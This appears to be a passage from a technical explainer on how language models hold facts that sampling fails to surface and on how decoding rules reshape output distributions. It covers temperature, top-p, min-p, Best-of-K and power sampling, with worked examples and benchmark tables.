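Gemma's sampled answers are mostly "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 samples. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, but even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5. The probe would therefore reject all six candidates if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5.

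### From better ranking to better answers

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples, much as best-of-N sampling uses a reward model's scores. The accuracies below are averages over the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority voting | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
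| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with missing correct answers added | 32.0% |
| Oracle choosing among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points. Adding the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it brings another 8.3 points, and Gekhman and colleagues emphasise that sampling prevents this second gain. But the oracle row shows that the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe selected one for only 23.7%. A perfect ranking of the samples would therefore have added 20.6 points to the probe's score, more than twice the gain from adding the missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples the probe did not select were lucky guesses.

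A large gap in K also didn't lead to a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the widest gap between internal and external scores, yet the probe raised its accuracy only from 22.7 to 23.7%, and to 27.6% with the missing answers added. Llama had the narrowest gap, and its accuracy rose from 22.1 to 25.4%, and to 34.5% with the missing answers added. One reason may be that K counts every correctly ranked pair, while the choice of answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

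### Recognising an answer and producing it

Gekhman and colleagues use "know" to mean ranking an answer correctly once it is given. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after "Volvo Buses" is already in its input, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states held "Volvo Buses" at the end of the question, when the model had to choose its first token. The name itself may have supplied the link between the bus and its maker.

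People face the same difference between a multiple-choice test and an open question. Part of it also appears in the models' output probabilities, because the prompt that asks for a judgement ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. The probe's advantage over that prompt therefore measures what only the hidden states reveal. For Llama, this advantage is 14%.

The probe's training could also account for some of the result. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training data, so the probe can't simply have memorised the answers. It could still have learned features common to correct answers to these four kinds of question. All of its positive examples matched the dataset's own wording, while its negative examples came from high-temperature sampling. When the researchers added a missing correct answer, it was the only candidate from the dataset, and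 its wording might have helped the probe pick it out. Adding incorrect names from the same dataset would test this.

Still, a probe that had only learned to prefer the dataset's style should have picked out the added answer much more often. The probe ranked the correct answer first for 9% of all questions, or roughly one in six of those for which every sample was wrong. The evidence for some hidden knowledge is good, but the exact size of the gap depends on the probe and the external scores tried. Sampling and grading so many answers also took so much compute that Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

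### Encoding and recall in larger models

Later work that didn't use hidden states found that much larger models also reproduce some facts in one setting and miss them in another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared what 13 models produced when the same fact came up in different contexts. Their benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

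One study separates encoding a fact from knowing it. It tests encoding by giving the model about 100 words of the original Wikipedia text, ending just before the answer, and asking it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. The model counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct on either task. The study tests knowledge with four questions asked without the text. For example, to test whether the model knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its responses to each of the four questions are correct. Each task gets eight responses, sampled at temperature 1.

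GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the strongest models when the study appeared, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without first writing out any reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts (26–34% elsewhere in the paper). In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model didn't encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As model size increased, a growing share of the remaining errors came from facts that the models did encode.

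The definitions create some of this gap, because encoding requires success on one of two tasks and knowledge requires success on all four of its tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%. Real tasks about the same fact are not independent, so this is only an illustration. The gap remains within each question direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when it reversed that order.

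In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. These models could pick out the band when it appeared among the options, but had more trouble naming it unaided. This matches the difference between recognising and producing an answer in the smaller models, and observing it requires no trained probe.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

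Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not directly know, and at most 20% of the facts that it did not encode. Thinking also made the answers more consistent, which is evidence against the possibility that it simply produced more varied answers, one of which happened to be right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the extra text mainly helps the model retrieve a stored fact. This is plausible because the facts require no chain of deductions, though some inference from related facts is hard to rule out.

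A fact that looks hidden under one prompt may appear in the model's ordinary output under another. Samples reflect the distribution for the prompt that produced them, so they can seriously understate what the same model would write in a more helpful context.

### Supplying the first token

An addition much smaller than a paragraph of Wikipedia can also be enough. In the three-response example, greedy decoding missed "Yes always" because it chose "No" as the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested how many factual errors depend on the first token. Their procedure, First-Token Cueing, places the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and lets the model continue by greedy decoding.

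They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would then be the whole answer. On the remaining questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40 to 50% for all but the three weakest models. It worked best when the correct token had already ranked high among the model's options. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors when that token had ranked between second and fifth, but fewer than a third when at least a thousand other tokens had ranked above it.

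A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. The benefit therefore comes from the particular token, but these results don't show how it helps. The token may just make the answer easier to guess, as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris without knowing the fact.

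Sok and colleagues controlled for this by pairing questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place or a person. They used only questions whose correct first token was not among those the model considered likely. They tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, which could not begin a correct answer. In the main comparison, the model had given the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. Because every token was correct for one question and wrong for another, tokens that are easy to continue in any context could not distort the result.

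The correct and wrong cues changed the model's answer about equally often, on 74% and 78% of questions for Llama-3.1 8B. Following the correct cue is therefore not evidence that a model knows the answer. The cues differed, however, in how confidently the model continued, which Sok and colleagues measured by the average entropy, or spread, of the next-token distributions. In the four models they tested this way, the continuation was more confident after the correct cue on 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

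That preference is well above chance but modest. Using Llama-3.1 8B's confidence to choose between the two cues raised exact-match accuracy on these questions from 15.3% to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when the model always received the correct cue. For the 70B model, accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 29.5%, compared with 35.7% with the correct cue. Some of the benefit of cueing thus reflects information already in the model, and some probably comes from information the cue adds.

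The models also reached the right answer without a cue for many of the corrected errors. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one of 16 sampled reasoning traces led to the right answer for 77% of the corrected errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. With 16 attempts, some of these successes may be luck, but the higher rates for the corrected errors suggest that the cue often helps the model give an answer it can reach by itself.

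Finding the right start is much harder than continuing it. For about 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, the correct start was already among its likely first tokens, so branching on those tokens could reach it. Sok and colleagues also searched over 36 possible first characters. This search produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions but raised accuracy only about as much as beam search did. The model continued the correct start more confidently than most alternatives, but usually less confidently than its original wrong start.

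## How token-level decoding rules change the distribution

Sok and colleagues supplied the first token themselves. In ordinary use, the decoding rule determines which tokens are possible at every step, including the first. Each rule turns the model's next-token distribution p into another distribution q, from which the software draws the next token. Some rules only reweight the tokens, so every response remains possible. Others give certain tokens zero probability, which shrinks the support, the set of responses that the rule can produce.

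### Temperature

Temperature only reweights. For a setting T, the rule is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

which amounts to dividing every logit by T before the softmax. T = 1 changes nothing. Values below 1 make probable tokens more probable, and as T approaches 0 the rule becomes greedy decoding. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

At T = 0.5, the rule squares each token's probability and renormalises. In the three-response example, "No" rises from 0.6 to 0.36/0.52, or 0.692, and "never" rises from 0.55 to 0.599. The complete responses "No never", "No sorry" and "Yes always" then have probabilities of 0.415, 0.278 and 0.308. "Yes always" was the most probable response at 0.40, but it is now less probable than "No never". Raising T to 2 instead increases the probability of "Yes always" to 0.450.

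This happens because the rule renormalises at every step. The new probability of a complete response is its old probability squared, divided by the denominator from each step. For the two responses that begin with "No", the denominators are 0.52 and 0.505. For "Yes always" they are 0.52 and 1, because its second token was already certain, so its squared probability is divided by a larger number than theirs. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses and dividing them all by the same denominator would have favoured "Yes always".

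High temperatures fail differently, by moving probability to tokens that the model had given almost none. In an example from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a model predicts the next token in a sentence that explains a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, and all the tokens outside the top six share about 0.1%. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and the tokens outside the top six share about 46%.

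### Why decoders remove improbable tokens

Improbable tokens also cause problems at ordinary temperatures. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p sampling in 2019, argued that the low-probability tail of a model's distribution is unreliable. Each tail token is very improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, a sampled response of 500 tokens has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one tail token, and the model then has to continue from it.

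One explanation for the tail is that a trained model behaves like a smoothed version of the true distribution, giving a little probability to tokens that should have none. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proposal to treat truncation as "desmoothing", the removal of this added probability.

Every truncation rule chooses a set S of tokens to keep and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1:

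$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)} \text{ for } v \in S, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The rules differ in how they choose S.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Its weakness is that k stays the same however concentrated the distribution is. With k = 50, it keeps "light" in the rainbow sentence, along with 49 much less likely tokens. In a sentence that introduces a new character, hundreds of names might be suitable, and top-k would exclude most of them.

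Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least p. The set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. With p = 0.5, the first step of the three-response example keeps only "No", because its probability, 0.6, exceeds p. "Yes always" can therefore never appear. The second step keeps only "never", so top-p sampling produces the same response as greedy decoding in this example.

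Top-p is less effective at removing the tail after a high temperature has flattened the distribution. For the rainbow sentence at T = 3, a threshold of 0.9 keeps most of the enlarged tail, because the kept tokens must add up to at least 90% of the probability. Even after rescaling, "light" has only 38.2%, and about 40% of draws give a token outside the original six.

### Min-p and locally typical sampling

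Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, compares each token with the most probable one. It keeps

$$S = \{v : p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}\}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability at that step. With a base of 0.1, the threshold for the rainbow sentence at T = 3 is 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" pass, with 80.9% and 19.1% after rescaling. In a second sentence, about a battle, the leading token has only 11.9% at T = 3, so the threshold falls to 1.19% and many more continuations survive.

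This comparison applies temperature before truncation. If truncation came first, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 would both keep only "light", and temperature would then have no effect.

Min-p keeps every token whose logit is within T × ln(1/$p_{\text{base}}$) of the highest. For a base of 0.1, that distance is 2.3 at T = 1 and 6.9 at T = 3, so the kept set still grows with temperature, though tokens in the tail don't enter it as easily as they do with top-p. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and proposes choosing the cutoff from the shape of the sorted logits instead. Top-k is sensitive because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. The kept set itself stays the same, since temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

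Locally typical sampling, from 2023, ranks tokens by how close their surprisal, −log p(v), is to the average surprisal at that step, which is the entropy H of the distribution:

$$\left| -\log p(v) - H \right|$$

Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the distribution's entropy, then keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen mass. Unlike the other rules, it can remove the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.59 nats, the most probable token has a surprisal of 1.20, and each of the others has a surprisal of 4.61. The rarer tokens are closer to the entropy, so a mass of 0.6 keeps 60 of them and removes the most probable one. At a mass of 0.95, the setting in Ji and colleagues' experiments, the rule can't remove any token with a probability above 0.05.

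The table shows what several settings do to the three-response example.

| Rule | No never | No sorry | Yes always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.330 | 0.270 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.450 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, base 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0 |
| Typical, mass 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

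The min-p base of 0.7 is much higher than the 0.05 to 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for general use. At 0.1, min-p would keep all three responses.

### Small cuts over a long response

Cutting a small share of the probability at each step can remove nearly all of the sequence distribution. If a rule cuts off the 1% tail at each of the 500 steps in the earlier calculation, the surviving responses held only 0.7% of the original probability. Top-p at 0.95 can discard up to 5% per step, and at that rate the surviving share is 0.6% after 100 tokens.

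The rule works as intended if most of the responses it discards contain a nonsensical word. But it discards a response if even one token falls below the cut, including when every other token is highly probable. It also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining responses, because it divides each response's probability by the share of next-token probability it kept at each step of that response.

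Truncation rules such as min-p are especially likely to remove a correct answer when the model gives it a low probability. For the Volvo B58 question, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the correct "Volvo" only 0.012. Unmodified sampling would produce "Volvo" about 12 times in 1,000 draws on average. If the first tokens have roughly the same probabilities as the answers, min-p with a base of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.076 and removes "Volvo", so a reward model could never select it.

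### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The table gives Mistral 7B's percentage of correct answers in their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
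| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Min-p degrades much more slowly as the temperature rises, but top-p at 0.7 has the best score in the table, with a lead over min-p that is smaller than the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6% at T = 3, while top-p scored 0.5%. Guessing would give 25%, so at that temperature the model using min-p seems able to name an option but to have lost most of its ability to find the right one.

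Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence, starting with the human ratings of quality and diversity. The original analysis had omitted the scores for sampling with temperature alone, a third of those collected. It had also pooled every setting into a single test, including one in which top-p used a poorly chosen threshold of 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the high-diversity setting, one for each combination of two ratings, three temperatures and two other samplers. Min-p was significantly better in five tests. After correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality at T = 3, compared with temperature alone.

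Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study that used a longer text and more sensible top-p thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in the new data: min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others.

They also ran a large sweep on GSM8K with nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tried 31 temperatures and six thresholds for each truncation rule, then compared the samplers' best scores over equal numbers of settings. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format, which came from their own public notebook, suited only Llama models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly identical results, except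 that min-p scored higher for two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

In a later revision of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues maintain that min-p is superior. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly choose one temperature and keep it. They also say that min-p and top-p perform about equally at temperatures up to 0.5.

The two sides partly answer different questions. The fixed-temperature results are good evidence that min-p tolerates high temperatures better than top-p does, but they don't show that switching helps a user who can tune the settings. The sweep suggests that it usually doesn't. However, the sweep measured only accuracy, on one benchmark and with models of at most 9 billion parameters. Min-p may still help when variety is the aim, as in fiction, but the human studies give only weak support for this.

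### Decoding as optimisation

The rules so far look like a collection of separate tricks. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive most of them from one problem. The "simplex" of the title is the set of all possible probability distributions over the vocabulary. At each step, the decoder chooses the distribution q that solves

$$\max_{q \in C} \left[ \sum_v q(v)\, z_v - \lambda\, \Omega(q) \right]$$

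The first term is the average logit under q, which is highest when all the probability is on the token with the highest logit. Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and C is the set of allowed distributions.

With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the solution is greedy decoding. To obtain temperature sampling, let Ω be the negative entropy, Σ q(v) log q(v), which penalises concentration on a few tokens. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another can bring no gain, so the following quantity must be the same constant η for every token:

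$$z_v - \lambda\,(1 + \log q(v)) = \eta$$

Solving for q(v) gives q(v) proportional to $e^{z_v/\lambda}$, which is the softmax at temperature λ. No token's probability reaches zero, because the marginal benefit of adding probability to a token grows without limit as q(v) approaches zero. Top-k and top-p use the same penalty but restrict C to distributions with no probability outside the kept set.

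A different penalty can produce zeros without a separate cut. If Ω is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the solution is

$$q(v) = \frac{\max(0,\; z_v - \eta)}{\lambda}$$

with η chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is known as sparsemax. In the example, "No" and "Yes" have logits of 0.405 and 0. With λ = 1, sparsemax gives them probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30. Once λ falls to 0.405 or below, "Yes" gets exactly zero.

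This account clarifies what each rule trades off, but it doesn't justify every choice. For top-k and top-p, the problem assumes a given set of kept tokens, so it provides no basis for preferring k = 50 to k = 20. Each problem also covers only a single step, and complete responses can behave quite differently, as the temperature example showed.

### The Best-of-K rule

Ji and colleagues use the same framework to design Best-of-K, a rule for users who draw several responses. It changes the next-token distribution before each draw so that plausible alternatives are more likely to appear at least once in K draws. Despite the similar name, it does not rank finished responses as best-of-N does.

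A token with probability q(v) appears at least once in K independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − q(v))^K. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and K is 4. They appear at least once with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.344. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second changes these to 0.998 and 0.590, so a negligible loss for one token buys a large gain for the other. Best-of-K adds this quantity to the objective:

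$$\max_q \left[ \sum_v q(v)\, z_v - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda\beta \sum_v w_v \left(1 - (1 - q(v))^K\right) \right]$$

The KL term measures how far q departs from the model's own distribution p and keeps the rule from making nonsensical tokens more likely. The weights $w_v$ determine which tokens are worth covering, and β sets how strongly coverage counts. The problem has no closed-form solution, so the software starts from p and improves it in a few small steps (five per token in the main experiments).

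The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.02 for Best-of-K.

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | 72.2 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 53.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| Best-of-K | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 |

At a temperature of 0.9, Best-of-K reaches 71.6%, 18.6 percentage points above temperature alone. This is still slightly below what temperature alone achieves at 0.25. At 0.1 and 0.25, Best-of-K is about level with the other rules.

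Much of the gain may come from effectively lowering the temperature. In a later appendix, Ji and colleagues show that without the coverage term, the exact solution is the model's own distribution at a different temperature. The coverage term has a small weight in these experiments (λβ = 0.004). With λ = 0.2, a nominal temperature of 0.9 becomes roughly 0.15, and lowering the temperature to that level without the method also scores about 72%. The nearly flat row for Best-of-K fits this explanation too. However, the software's five steps only approximate the exact solution, so the true reduction may be smaller.

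These experiments also measured accuracy, although the rule's purpose is to improve the contents of a set of K responses. The September 2026 follow-up, *Composable Decoding*, measured both accuracy and the set's contents with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The table compares standard samplers with the version of Best-of-K that favours moderately probable alternatives.

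| Benchmark and model | pass@1, standard | pass@1, Best-of-K | pass@16, standard | pass@16, Best-of-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 64.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.7 | 21.2 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Instruction following, LFM2.5-1.2B-Base | 50.5 | 50.6 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| Programming, Gemma-4-26B | 56.6 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |

On MATH500, individual samples are correct more often, but a set of 16 is no more likely to contain a correct answer. The clearest gain at 16 samples is on GPQA Diamond, where the four answer options make lucky guesses likely. The standard samplers in this table used a temperature of 0.5. At 0.25 on MATH500, without Best-of-K, one sample is correct 62.8% of the time and a set of 16 contains a correct answer 92.0% of the time. Adding Best-of-K at that temperature raises the first figure by 2.4 points and doesn't raise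 the second.

A set of responses can therefore cover more tokens without covering more correct answers. The formula is written as if all K responses shared the same preceding text at every step, but they usually diverge early. When Ji and colleagues rewarded token coverage alone and doubled the strength of that reward, pass@1 on MATH500 fell from 63.4% to 41.0% and pass@16 fell from 89.4% to 87.8%. The best temperature for a set of N responses is a separate question and depends on N.

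### Access to the controls

Applying any of these rules requires control over the step between computing the logits and sampling a token, which people who run open models have. Nguyen and colleagues list min-p as a built-in option in Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used software packages for running such models. Ji and colleagues provide Best-of-K as an add-on for Transformers and vLLM, and report that generation with rules of this kind took 1.13 to 2.88 times as long as with the standard samplers.

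Users of commercial interfaces can change only the settings the provider offers. A rule such as Best-of-K requires the logits of many tokens at every step, so users can't apply it through an interface that returns only text. They can still draw several responses and rank them, but the provider's decoding rule determines which responses can appear.

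## Sharpening whole responses instead of single tokens

A user who wants one good response may ask the decoder to favour whatever the model considers probable. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time, and in the three-response example it made the most probable response, "Yes always", less probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening complete responses instead. Their target is the power distribution:

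$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha$$

The sum Z runs over all complete responses, so the rule renormalises once, whereas temperature renormalises at every token. Setting α = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as α grows, all the probability moves to the most probable response. The table compares each exponent with the matching temperature, T = 1/α.

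| Rule | No never | No sorry | Yes always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.330 | 0.270 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| Power, α = 2 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.468 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.258 | 0.165 |
| Power, α = 4 | 0.277 | 0.124 | 0.598 |

At α = 2, the probability of "Yes always" is 0.16 / (0.1089 + 0.0729 + 0.16) ≈ 0.468. The two rules therefore produce different distributions, and the difference grows as the sharpening gets stronger.

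The power distribution favours probable texts, which may not give the most probable answer. In one yes-or-no example, "no" has a total probability of 0.60, split between two wordings that are each less probable than the single wording of "yes". The total for "no" falls to 0.53 at α = 2 and to 0.40 at α = 4.

### The factor that temperature leaves out

The two rules weight the first token differently. Temperature adds the probabilities of all responses that begin with "No" and then squares the total, which gives (0.33 + 0.27)², or 0.36. The power distribution squares each probability first and then adds, which gives 0.33² + 0.27², or about 0.18. Both rules give 0.16 for "Yes", which has only one continuation.

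Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that a single factor accounts for the whole difference. For a candidate token v,

$$\pi_\alpha(v \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p(v \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha\, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{text so far}, v)^\alpha$$

where c runs over all the ways to complete the response after v. The first part is ordinary temperature sampling. The factor ζ measures how concentrated the continuations are. It is 1 for "Yes", and 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505, for "No". With ten equally likely continuations and α = 4, it would be only 0.001.

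Ji and colleagues illustrate why this might help with reasoning. In their example, a model asked for 2 + 2 plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model plans in only 16.5% of responses, but under the power distribution with α = 4 it plans in about 55%. The example assumes that the model's continuations are most concentrated where its reasoning is sound. A model that is confidently wrong also has concentrated continuations, and the power distribution would favour the mistake.

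Computing ζ or Z exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation, so all practical methods approximate the power distribution.

### Resampling part of a response

Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general method for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. Their version builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block at a temperature of 1/α, it makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. Each attempt picks a random position, regenerates everything from there to the end of the block, and replaces the old text y with the new text y′ with probability

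$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The first fraction favours probable texts, and Z cancels out of it. The second corrects for the procedure proposing some texts more often than others.

Suppose α = 2, the current response is "No never", and regenerating from the first token gives "Yes always". The first fraction is (0.40/0.33)², or 1.47, and the second is 0.415/0.308, or 1.35. Their product exceeds 1, so the sampler always makes this change. It makes the reverse change with probability 0.505, which is the missing factor for "No". Repeating such steps indefinitely would produce each response with exactly its probability under the power distribution, but ten attempts per block are not guaranteed to be enough.

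Karan and Du calculate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when responses are 679 tokens long, the average length on MATH500.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling at α = 4 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each training question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The GRPO models had been trained on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks graded by running tests. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct.

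| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
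| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on mathematics and does better on programming, which GRPO had not trained them for. This is an impressive result for a method that needs no training and no correct answers. Its 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for the method, however, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming and barely better at mathematics.

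A low temperature alone provides much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The remaining gains on HumanEval and GPQA are hard to judge from this table, since a single score on so few questions has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up with the same main title, reran the method on these benchmarks with five models, averaging over eight runs. It scored 2 to 5 points higher than low temperature on MATH500 and 2 to 4 points higher on HumanEval, so sharpening whole responses has a real but modest advantage in mathematics and programming. On GPQA, it scored slightly lower than low temperature for four of the five models.

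Zhou and colleagues also explain why the method may be slow. The sampler regenerates from a random position, which usually falls in the middle of routine working, so it rewrites details and seldom revisits an early choice such as the proof strategy. Their version regenerates mostly from positions where the model's uncertainty has just jumped. When they regenerated repeatedly from a single position, 63% of the final answers were distinct for positions with the largest jumps, against 47% for those with the smallest. On MATH500, their version raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%, but the gain was under one point for three of the five models.

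### Rollouts and parallel responses

Metropolis-Hastings is slow partly because each revision can start only after the previous one finishes. Ji and colleagues avoid revisions by estimating the missing factor directly. Their method takes the eight most probable candidates for the next step, generates eight trial continuations (rollouts) of each, and averages $p(c)^{\alpha-1}$ over each candidate's rollouts. The exponent is α − 1 rather than α because probable continuations already appear more often among the rollouts. In the example with α = 2, 55% of the rollouts after "No" contribute 0.55 and 45% contribute 0.45, which averages to the correct 0.505.

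Each factor's estimate is unbiased, but putting the estimates into a ratio introduces a bias. Ji and colleagues remove most of it by recomputing the ratio with each rollout left out in turn. Without this correction, accuracy dropped by 4.3 points on average. The full method scored 70.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as Metropolis-Hastings, and was up to ten times as fast. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 75.8%, but a majority vote over 16 ordinary responses reached 78.9%, higher than GRPO. Voting is also much simpler, though it isn't always possible.

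Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses in parallel. The software writes 64 responses at a temperature of 1/α and gives each a weight. At every step, it multiplies the weight by

$$\sum_u p(u \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha$$

Temperature sampling divides by this quantity at that step, so multiplying by the weight undoes the renormalisation at each token. At α = 2, the weight is 0.52 × 0.505, or 0.263, for "No never" and 0.52 for "Yes always". Multiplying each weight by the response's probability at T = 0.5, which is 0.415 for "No never" and 0.308 for "Yes always", gives 0.109 and 0.160, the squares of the original probabilities. A response keeps a high weight if the model put most of its probability on one token at every step.

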